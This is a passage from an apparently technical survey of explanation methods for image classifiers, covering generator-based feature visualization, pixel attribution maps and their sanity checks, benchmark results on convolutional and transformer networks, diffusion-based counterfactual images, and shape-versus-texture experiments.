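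On ImageNet, the researchers examined the five neurons most active for the class "dog sled". Human annotators had already marked all five as spurious, and DEXTER's pictures and descriptions were consistent with this, since none of the five features included a sled. In a separate study, 100 participants compared the pictures with heatmaps of where the classifier's features were active. They more often matched DEXTER's pictures to the heatmaps by meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture or colour.

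The next test used DEXTER's words to find groups of images on which a classifier does badly. One task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. The other was to separate water birds from land birds in Waterbirds, where some birds appear against the other kind's usual background. CLIP sorted the images by their similarity to the words, and the researchers retrained the classifier to do well on the group where it performed worst.

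| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Worst-group training with true group labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Worst-group training with keywords from captions (B2T) | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| LADDER, which forms groups with a language model | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Worst-group training with DEXTER's words | 91.3% | 90.5% |

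Training on the resulting groups worked about as well as training with the true labels, which is good evidence that the words pick out real weaknesses. Finding the words required no data, but sorting and retraining both used the dataset, so the researchers' description of the method as data-free applies only to finding the words.

The evidence for the written reports is weaker. The researchers trained classifiers on FairFaces, a set of portraits, to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One version of the training data overrepresented men in the younger group and women in the older one, and another was balanced. DEXTER's reports had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.92 with reports that the same system wrote from the training images. But the similarity was about as high for the balanced classifier as for the biased one, so some of it probably comes from the shared subject and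 format. After the researchers told people about the biases in the data, they rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average.

Prompts work best for things that have names. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one DINOv3 feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. They also prove that restricting the search to prompts can only increase the divergence from natural images needed to reach a given average activation. This matters less for ImageNet classes, which a text-to-image model can usually generate from their names.

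### Two classifiers and one generator

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, give the optimizer more freedom. They use a version of Stable Diffusion in which the starting noise and the text vectors fully determine the image, and they adjust both, with separate text vectors for every denoising step. This is still optimization, so it doesn't show how common different images are. Its main strength is in comparing two classifiers, f and g, by maximizing the difference between their probabilities for the same class:

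p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

The search starts from an image that Stable Diffusion generates from the class name. A detail that the generator adds to every image of the class increases the difference between the two classifiers' outputs only if they respond to it differently.

One comparison paired a network trained on ImageNet with a classifier based on CLIP, which picks the class whose name best matches the image. The search produced images of waffles that the CLIP classifier labeled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labeled "steel arch bridge", and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table that it labeled "wooden spoon". It also produced an image of the words "space bar" against a background of stars, which the CLIP classifier classified as the keyboard key. These errors suggest that the classifier responds to parts of the class name separately.

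Augustin and colleagues then searched a large collection of web images for real pictures of the same kinds and found the same errors as in the generated pictures, which confirmed that the errors weren't artefacts of the generator. In ImageNet's validation set, the CLIP classifier labelled 14% of the viaducts as steel arch bridges.

The same method can optimize a picture for a single neuron. In one ImageNet classifier, four neurons all responded to water, but each responded strongly to the pictures made for it and not to those made for the other three. The pictures therefore showed differences between the neurons that the word "water" doesn't capture. However, the starting prompts depended on the training data. A vision-language model listed the objects in the training images that activated each neuron most, and the search began with the object whose Stable Diffusion picture produced the highest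 activation.

### Class images without a generator

Some classifiers can produce recognizable pictures of their classes from their own gradients. To make a classifier robust to adversarial examples, researchers train it on images altered slightly to cause as many errors as possible. Changing an image's pixels along the gradient of such a classifier's score for a class tends to add shapes and parts of that class, while an ordinary classifier's gradient mostly adds noise.

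Suppose that 10,000 pixels are each 0.01 brighter on average in zebra photographs than in horse photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier that adds them up may separate the two animals well, but darkening each pixel in a zebra photograph by 0.02, which hardly anyone would notice, reverses the difference. Stripes whose light and dark parts differ by 0.5 remain clear after this change. This suggests why adversarial training moves weight from the faint pattern to the stripes, which gradient ascent then draws.

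These pictures contain no knowledge from a generator, but they describe only the robust classifier. Augustin and colleagues compared a robust vision transformer with an ordinary one of the same size. Both mostly recognized the initial pictures. Changing the pictures to maximize the networks' disagreement kept the shapes of the objects but gave them smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The robust network became more confident, while the ordinary network's confidence fell to zero. Earlier studies had also found that robust networks rely more on shape. A robust network's picture of a zebra is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary network has learned. The picture is also still made by maximizing a class score, and the variety among several such pictures depends largely on where the optimizer starts.

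### How much comes from the generator

A convincing image of a zebra on grassland may come mostly from the generator, which has also learned what zebras look like. This is the main objection to the 2016 generator method, and it applies to every method that uses a generator. The generator's influence is partly appropriate when the goal is to show typical appearance, because the formula contains p(x) and the grass should appear in the image. But the result is wrong if the generator's images differ from the photographs the classifier will receive.

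Zhou and colleagues replaced a generator trained on ImageNet with one trained only on 70,000 faces. The first quality measure fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and the second barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow generator can distort the explanation and that viewers should interpret the pictures with the generator in mind. But both measures concern image quality, so the test doesn't show how much of the content changed. A sharp face could score well on both without containing anything that the feature responds to.

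Another of their experiments bears more directly on the objection. They added a second source of guidance that rewarded pictures CLIP matched to a description of a great white shark. As this guidance grew stronger, the content of the pictures changed markedly, but the DINOv3 feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Pictures with very different content can therefore activate a feature about equally strongly. Here the CLIP guidance helped determine which of them appeared, and a generator's biases could do the same.

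DEXTER's comparison of prompts gives a rough idea of how much the classifier contributes. It used 100 pictures for each of 30 ImageNet classes, 15 that annotators associated with core features and 15 with spurious ones.

| Prompt | Pictures that activate the class, core features | Pictures that activate the class, spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
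| DEXTER's optimized words | 87.9 | 63.0 |

For the classes with core features, the optimized prompt was hardly better than the class name alone, which uses no information from the classifier. A successful picture of such a class is therefore weak evidence about the classifier. For the classes with spurious features, optimization added 20 points, so the classifier must have supplied information that the name did not. The results varied widely from class to class. DEXTER also reports recovering relevant features when the search started with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". A bad starting word therefore need not spoil the result, but Stable Diffusion, which generated the pictures, had already learned what tigers look like.

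Nguyen and colleagues found that their 2016 generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images, so it did not force every picture to look realistic. Their clearest case involved a captioning network. When they optimized images to make it produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches and trees without any birds. A generator that was just illustrating the sentence would have drawn a bird. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

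## Attribution of a class score to parts of an image

Attribution methods take one photograph and one of its class scores and calculate how much each part of the photograph contributed, usually drawing the result as a heatmap. In the strictest version of the task, every pixel i gets a number a_i, and the numbers add up to the difference between the image's score and the score of a baseline image x′ that contains nothing of interest:

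Σ a_i = s(x) − s(x′)

This leaves open which image to use as the baseline and how to divide the score among pixels that affect it only in combination. Many popular methods only rank the regions and don't divide the score among them.

### The gradient and its integral

The simplest map, which Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013, shows the size of the gradient of the class score s at each pixel, |∂s/∂x_i|. It needs only one run of backpropagation. The map is often noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added.

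The gradient can also miss a feature that the whole score depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example equivalent to s(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x has raised the score from 0 to 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image:

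a_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so the attribution to x is 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions always add up to s(x) − s(x′) because the sum of the integrals is the total change in the score along the line. This property is called completeness. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, which usually brings the sum within 5% of the correct value.

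An image of two pixels has the score s = min(x₁, x₂), which is high only if both are bright. The image is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Every point on the line between them has the form (t, 3t), so the first pixel is the darker one and determines the score. It gets a credit of 1 and the second pixel gets 0. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, its score is still 0, but the line consists of the points (1, 3t). The score rises only while 3t is below 1, and only because of the second pixel, which now gets all the credit.

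Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path by showing that other paths can give two interchangeable pixels different scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. None of these axioms determines the baseline, and other theorems limit what any complete, linear method can reveal about a model.

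### Weighting feature maps

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works with the channels of a late layer instead of the pixels. For each channel k, it averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions, and uses the result to weight the channel's activations A^k:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s/∂A^k_ij

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose the layer has four positions, a stripe channel with activations (4, 2, 0, 0) and a grass channel with activations (0, 2, 4, 4). If the channels' weights are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sums are (2, 0.5, −1, −1). Replacing the negative sums with zero gives the map (2, 0.5, 0, 0), in which a viewer can't distinguish grass that lowers the score from a region that has no effect.

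The map has the same resolution as the layer it is computed from. Many networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, and enlarging it to 224 by 224 pixels turns each position into a block 32 pixels wide. For a vision transformer, the program first arranges the patch vectors in a grid. It usually takes these vectors from just before the last block, because the classifier computes its scores from only the class token, so the final patch vectors have no gradient.

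### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used in 2013, requires no gradients. A program slides a grey square across the photograph and records how far the class score or probability falls at each position. The method misses evidence that appears twice in the image. In a photograph of two zebras, covering either one may leave the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter.

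*RISE* (2018) covers many regions at once. It generates thousands of random masks M, where M_i is 1 if pixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, multiplies the image by each mask and computes

a_i = E[s(x ⊙ M) M_i] / E[M_i]

As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is the average score of the masked images in which pixel i is visible, if one ignores the masks' soft edges. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of the two zebras is visible and 0 otherwise, and each mask shows each region with probability ½. Each zebra gets 1, while a patch of sky gets ¾, the average score over all masks. Even an irrelevant region gets a positive value, so only the differences between regions are meaningful. The masks have to be coarse to cover whole objects. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, used 4,000 masks drawn on a grid of 8 by 8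 cells.

### What to put in place of a pixel

All these methods except the plain gradient and Grad-CAM compare the image with one in which something is absent. The table shows their results for the image (1, 3) and the score min(x₁, x₂). It includes the Shapley rule, here with unrevealed pixels set to the baseline.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
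| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion, hidden pixel set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion, hidden pixel set to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE, pixels visible half the time, hidden ones set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Occlusion with zeros gives each pixel the full score because replacing either pixel with 0 lowers the minimum to 0. Occlusion with ones gives neither pixel any credit because replacing either with 1 leaves the minimum at 1.

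Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition. But the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, x_i − x′_i. This difference is zero for a black pixel, so a zebra's black stripes get no credit however much the network relies on them, and a white baseline does the same to the white stripes. One remedy is to average the attributions over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that they then add up to the image's score minus the baselines' average score.

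Covering a region with a grey square also makes the photograph unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Filling the region with a blurred copy of the photograph makes the change less abrupt, but blurring removes stripes more thoroughly than it removes grass or sky.

### From single maps to a class

A heatmap applies to one image, so learning about a class requires combining heatmaps from many images. The easiest way is to average them. If each map is complete, the average map sums to the images' mean score minus the baseline score. For the stripes-and-grass classifier, integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) attribute 2x₁ to stripes and 0 to grass. The average attribution over the images in the class is about 3 for stripes and 0 for grass, although these images contain plenty of grass.

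Averaging works here because the first number represents stripes in every image. In photographs, the same pixel may show a flank in one picture and sky in the next, so averaging is useful mainly for aligned images, such as centred digits, cropped faces or brain scans. With other pictures, it tends to produce a blur in the middle, and positive and negative values can cancel.

Clustering the heatmaps of a class separates the different patterns in them. Spectral relevance analysis (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) makes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same coarse size and links each one to those most similar to it. If A is the matrix of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength, the number of zero eigenvalues of D − A equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, two separate groups of three fully linked maps, with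 all links of strength 1, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If a link of strength 0.1 joins the groups, the second eigenvalue rises only to 0.06, and the large gap between it and the third still indicates two groups.

A person then looks at the photographs in each group and tries to work out what the network used. The technique is best known for exposing a classifier that recognized many horses by a copyright notice on the photographs. It suits such cases because the notice always appeared in roughly the same place. Photographs classified by a spurious feature that can appear anywhere, such as grass, are less likely to form their own group.

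Even a correct map locates the evidence for a class but seldom identifies it. If the map highlights a zebra's flank, the network may be responding to stripes, short fur, high contrast or the curve of the belly. The map also cannot mark a feature whose absence raised the score.

Finer maps sometimes hint at which features a network uses. In a network that grades eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside, which suggests that the network relies on the boundary. But they acknowledge that their method does not address how features interact or what logic the network applies to them. Methods that attribute the score to concepts instead of pixels try to address part of this limitation.

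### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector can produce a picture similar to a heatmap that outlines the animal, without using the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether maps change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, starting at the output and moving towards the pixels. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and class and compared it with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact.

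The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input. The bird was still visible after several steps of randomization, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

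The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the result. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training data. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit.

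### Disputes over the test

In a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo and colleagues reported that maps barely depended on a network's weights. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, published the first reply, *A Note about*, before the full paper appeared. They traced the result for their method to the way the maps were compared. The comparison ignored signs, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, so with a black baseline their attributions are zero for any network. Two maps that share so many zeros correlate strongly whatever their remaining values are.

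When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by random vectors gives 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero. The full paper reports signed and unsigned results separately. Its warning about viewers still applies because many programs draw only the absolute values.

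Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images used in sanity checks. If a photograph contains one centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, and a correct map for the trained network will look similar. They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one set of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted both objects for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what a network has learned, though the difference may not be visible on ordinary photographs of single objects.

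*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticizes both the scoring and the procedure of these checks. SSIM, a common similarity measure, has the covariance of the two maps as a factor in its numerator. Independent random noise has a covariance of zero, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get nearly the best possible score while explaining nothing. This favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient.

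Their other objection is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, it can't affect the score whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map must leave it blank both before and after the randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized the upper part of a VGG-16, lakes and grass remained irrelevant and the outline of a fish remained relevant. In a ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the 1,000 class scores stayed correlated with the originals after one layer was randomized.

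They also compared the methods by blurring the most highly rated regions. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards and divides each neuron's share among its inputs. In the randomization test, the plain gradient and integrated gradients had done better.

The test is therefore weak evidence for ranking methods. A large change in a map may be noise, and a small one may be correct if trained layers remain or the picture has only one object. The test can still catch a method whose maps never depend on the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing it necessary but not sufficient, which is too strong given these objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) more cautiously uses it as a complementary check. One method examined in that paper gave almost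 identical maps, with a rank correlation of about 1.00, after the last three layers of a VGG-16 were randomized.

### Recent benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 attribution methods to eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each. One of its measures, the pointing game, is the fraction of maps whose highest value falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random point scores about 0.61. The table shows some of the results for a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16), one that computes attention within windows (Swin-B) and one with a linear form of attention that needs less computation (EfficientViT-B2).

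| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Grad-CAM was among the best methods on the first three networks but worse than a random point on the fourth. The rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of networks, so a method's success on ResNet-50 is weak evidence of how well it will work on a transformer.

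The maps are also less precise than the high scores suggest. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of a map's total that lies within the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51, and its score on EfficientViT-B2 was 0.27. None of the gradient or Grad-CAM methods they tested this way exceeded 0.60 on any network.

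*HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 earlier methods on 10 networks, and every method failed on at least one family of designs. It found the same failure on EfficientViT and attributes it to the lack of a final grid of features. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT does have a 7 by 7 grid, but its activations varied much less from place to place than Swin-B's. Their explanation is more convincing because they inspected the grid directly, although they measured the variation on only 20 images.

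Both benchmarks give higher scores to maps that highlight the object, whether or not those maps are faithful to the network. If a network recognizes zebras by the grass, a faithful map should highlight the grass, but it would score lower. Nishankar and colleagues also discarded the signs of all attributions before scoring them, which puts methods with meaningful signs, such as integrated gradients, at a disadvantage.

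Measures of faithfulness also have problems. Faithfulness correlation, a standard measure, alters random sets of pixels and checks whether the class score changes more when the attribution map rates those pixels highly. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, every method averaged between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences were not statistically significant. *HiLRP* attributes these results to networks' tolerance of missing regions. The test settings may also contribute, since each trial altered only 224 features of an image with 50,176 pixels.

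Removing whole patches in order of importance separates the methods better. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) deleted all 196 patches of each image one at a time, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves, and a larger difference means a better map. On ImageNet, LRP scored 0.34. The paper's own method, BiCAM, which keeps evidence against the class, scored 0.38.

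Attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, scored 0.27. It averages each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers. This calculation doesn't use the class score, so the map is the same for every class. For a photograph of a zebra and a horse, the map can't show which region supports which animal.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) suggests that larger networks don't solve these problems. Software details can matter as much as the choice of method. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM's maps for ViT-B/16 changed after slight alterations to the image, they got 1.94 with a widely used implementation and 0.27 with their own minimal one. They also found little benefit from slower methods. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds,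 but Grad-CAM located objects better on most of the networks.

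## Changing the input and watching the class change

A heatmap that highlights a zebra's flank doesn't show whether the network responds to the stripes. The most direct way to find out is to change the stripes, leave everything else alone and run the classifier again. If only the stripes have changed, any difference in the output is due to them and not to features that merely accompany stripes in photographs. Researchers either have a program search for a change that alters the predicted class or design the change themselves.

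### Counterfactual images and adversarial noise

A counterfactual image shows what would have to be different about a photograph of a horse for the classifier to call it a zebra. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set three criteria. The classifier must give the target class a high probability (validity), the image must differ little from the original (closeness), and it must look like a natural photograph (realism). One way to combine them is to search for the image x′ that maximizes

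log P(t | x′) − λ d(x, x′) + μ log p(x′)

Here t is the target class, d is a distance from the original image x, and λ and μ set how much closeness and realism count.

Without the last term, the search usually ends in adversarial noise. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the score's gradient has an average size of 0.01 per value, and we move every value by one of its 255 brightness levels, or about 0.004, in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by about 150,528 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 6 points, and nobody can see the difference. The result is valid, extremely close to the original and just as realistic, but it doesn't show a person anything about zebras.

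Adversarially robust classifiers largely avoid this problem because following their gradients produces visible features, but they are less accurate. For other classifiers, researchers use a generative model to restrict the search to plausible images.

### A counterfactual from a diffusion model

Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, first adds noise to the photograph, up to step 100 of a 200-step diffusion process. This erases details such as fur but leaves the general layout. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, guided by the classifier as in the samplers described earlier. At each step, the program computes two gradients from the estimated clean image. One, g_c, is the direction that raises the log-probability of the target class fastest. The other, g_d, is the direction that most increases the distance from the original photograph, measured as the sum of absolute pixel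 differences. The program scales both to length 1 and shifts the image in proportion to

0.1 g_c − 0.15 g_d

Because the lengths are fixed, the same two weights work for different photographs and classifiers. Blended Diffusion, an earlier image-editing method adapted for comparison, needed new settings for each image.

For an ordinary classifier, this procedure still changes almost nothing that a person can see. In one example, a ladybug became a "weevil" with a probability of 0.99 without any meaningful change, so a diffusion model alone does not prevent adversarial noise. DVCE therefore borrows the gradient of a robust classifier. If it points more than 30 degrees away from g_c, the program rotates it until the angle is 30 degrees. The resulting direction is

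0.87 g_c + 0.5 r

where r is the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to g_c, scaled to length 1. A small step in this direction still raises the original classifier's log-probability 87% as fast as the best possible step.

It is less clear which classifier's features the picture then shows. The ordinary gradient produces no visible features by itself, and with an angle of 15 degrees or less, features of the target class often failed to appear. The visible changes therefore depend on the robust classifier. Augustin and colleagues repeated the procedure with three different robust models, and the pictures varied about as little as they did between random starts. This is somewhat reassuring, but three robust models could produce similar orangutans even if the classifier under study used only some of those features. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*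 (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no robust model and uses attribution to choose the region to edit.

The main comparison used a robust ResNet-50, so it did not test the borrowed gradient. The third method in the table, SVCE, changes the pixels directly within a limited distance of the original image. The last three rows are based on judgments by 20 machine-learning researchers who did not know which method had made each picture.

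| Measure | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| Sum of absolute pixel changes | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
| FID (lower is more realistic) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Judged to show meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Judged subtle but understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

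A method that returned the original photograph would normally get a good FID score. To prevent this, the researchers split the classes in half, turned images from one half into classes from the other, and compared the results with real photographs of the target classes. All three methods scored better on this test than unedited photographs, which score 41.5, so they all added some features of the target class.

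The human ratings of realism had no such safeguard. When Blended Diffusion was used to turn a siamang into a gorilla, it left the ape nearly unchanged, and 80% of the raters found the result realistic while only 20% saw meaningful gorilla features. A method can thus score well on realism by barely changing the image. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) also notes that evaluations of such methods differ widely and often consist of looking at individual examples.

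DVCE's most useful results are its unexpected edits. When the target was "bee", it added flowers but no bee. Edits towards "tench", a fish, added human hands and faces, and edits towards "tiger cat" added a tiger's face. The training photographs explain these edits. Flowers often fill more of a bee picture than the bee does, anglers hold up their tench for the camera, and the "tiger cat" class includes tigers. The flowers and tiger faces also appeared with two ordinary classifiers, not just the robust one, though not equally strongly. An edit that adds flowers and no bee is fairly strong evidence about the classifier and not just the generator, as were the captioning network's branches without birds.

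### Reflecting an image in the decision boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that a counterfactual made with a separate generative model might not follow the classifier's decision boundary. Their method, Mirror-CFE, first finds where the counterfactual should lie in the classifier's feature space, then generates the image.

Most classifiers compute their scores from a final feature vector z with a linear layer. The points at which two classes have equal scores form a flat surface, which Mirror-CFE treats as a mirror. If D is the signed distance of z from this surface and n is the unit vector perpendicular to it, the method moves z to

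z_k = z − 2kD n

At k = 0.5 the point lies on the surface. At k = 1 it is the mirror image of the original point, and the probabilities of the two classes are swapped. If the classifier gives a digit a probability of 0.9 for "4" and 0.1 for "9", the probability of "9" rises to 0.5 at k = 0.5, 0.75 at k = 0.75 and 0.9 at k = 1. With more than two classes, the other scores interfere, so a numerical search has to adjust the mirror point.

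A decoder network then turns z_k into an image. It is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real and that, when passed through the classifier, yield nearly the same features and probabilities as z_k. For larger images, the decoder also receives details from the classifier's earlier layers, and a class activation map limits where it can change them.

Chowdhury and colleagues first added an ordinary penalty for departing from the original image, but the decoder learned to produce adversarial noise. They then replaced the penalty with a rule about ratios of distances. If z_k is twice as far from the features of some real "9" as from those of the original "4", the new image should be twice as far from that "9" in pixels, to within 20%. This forces the pixels to change visibly as the features move towards the target class.

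To detect adversarial noise, the researchers blurred each counterfactual slightly and checked whether it still belonged to the target class. The table gives the share of valid counterfactuals before and after blurring. PGD is a standard adversarial attack, and C3LT is an earlier counterfactual method. The Mirror-CFE figures are for the first image on the path at which the class changes.

| Images | PGD | C3LT | Mirror-CFE |
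|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Clothing | 1.00 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Blood cells | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The result on digits supports the method, whose FID of 3.25 was also better than C3LT's 8.95. But the blur test is unreliable, since nearly all of the outright adversarial images of blood cells survived blurring. Chowdhury and colleagues themselves describe Mirror-CFE's first counterfactuals as adversarial in the blood-cell example and in two of their three clothing examples, although these sets score 0.99. Visible changes appeared only as k approached 1. Removing the rule about ratios made little difference to the clothing scores.

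They measured faithfulness as the difference between the classifier's confidence in the finished image and the intended confidence. The average difference was 0.014 for digits, 0.024 for clothing and 0.015 for blood cells. They report this only for their own method, because the others have no intended confidence to compare with. These results show that the decoder produces images close to the intended confidence, but adding invisible noise to an image could do the same, so a good result doesn't mean that the visible changes caused the new class. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that existing methods concentrate on image quality and keeping changes small, and neglect whether the explanation is faithful, understandable and sufficient.

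The path itself can be informative. For a "4" that the classifier had mistaken for a "9", the top of the digit bent upwards when k was nearly 0.8, and the confidence in "4" rose sharply. For a coat mistaken for a shirt, the path removed a checked pattern, which is common on the shirts in that dataset. The method needs a classifier that averages its final features over all positions, which most vision transformers do not do.

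### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Researchers can also make the change by hand to test a specific hypothesis. The best-known example is the cue-conflict experiment that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network's label for this image, "cat" or "elephant", shows whether it relied on shape or texture.

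*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 1,280 cue-conflict images combine 160 pictures that supply shapes with 48 that supply textures, in 16 categories. Shape bias is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. All other answers are excluded. People mostly chose the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture, with a texture share of 0.77 for a ResNet-50. For years, researchers took this as evidence that such networks recognize objects by texture.

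*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) finds three faults in the design. The "texture" also carries colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs on a boat. It covers the background as well as the object, so the network receives far more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

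The experiment also measures which cue wins when shape and texture conflict, which is different from how much the network needs each cue. Suppose a cat's shape adds 2 points to the cat score and its texture adds 3, elephants work the same way, and all other scores are 0. A cat with elephant skin then gets 2 points for "cat" and 3 for "elephant", so the network follows texture in every conflict and has a complete texture bias. But it doesn't need texture to recognize an ordinary cat, because "cat" still wins by 2 points to 0 when the texture is removed from the photograph.

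### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed shape, texture or colour from ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and measured the loss of accuracy. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the patches, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose its category from a list of written names instead of icons.

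The table shows the accuracy that remained, as a share of the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
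| Vision transformer from CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

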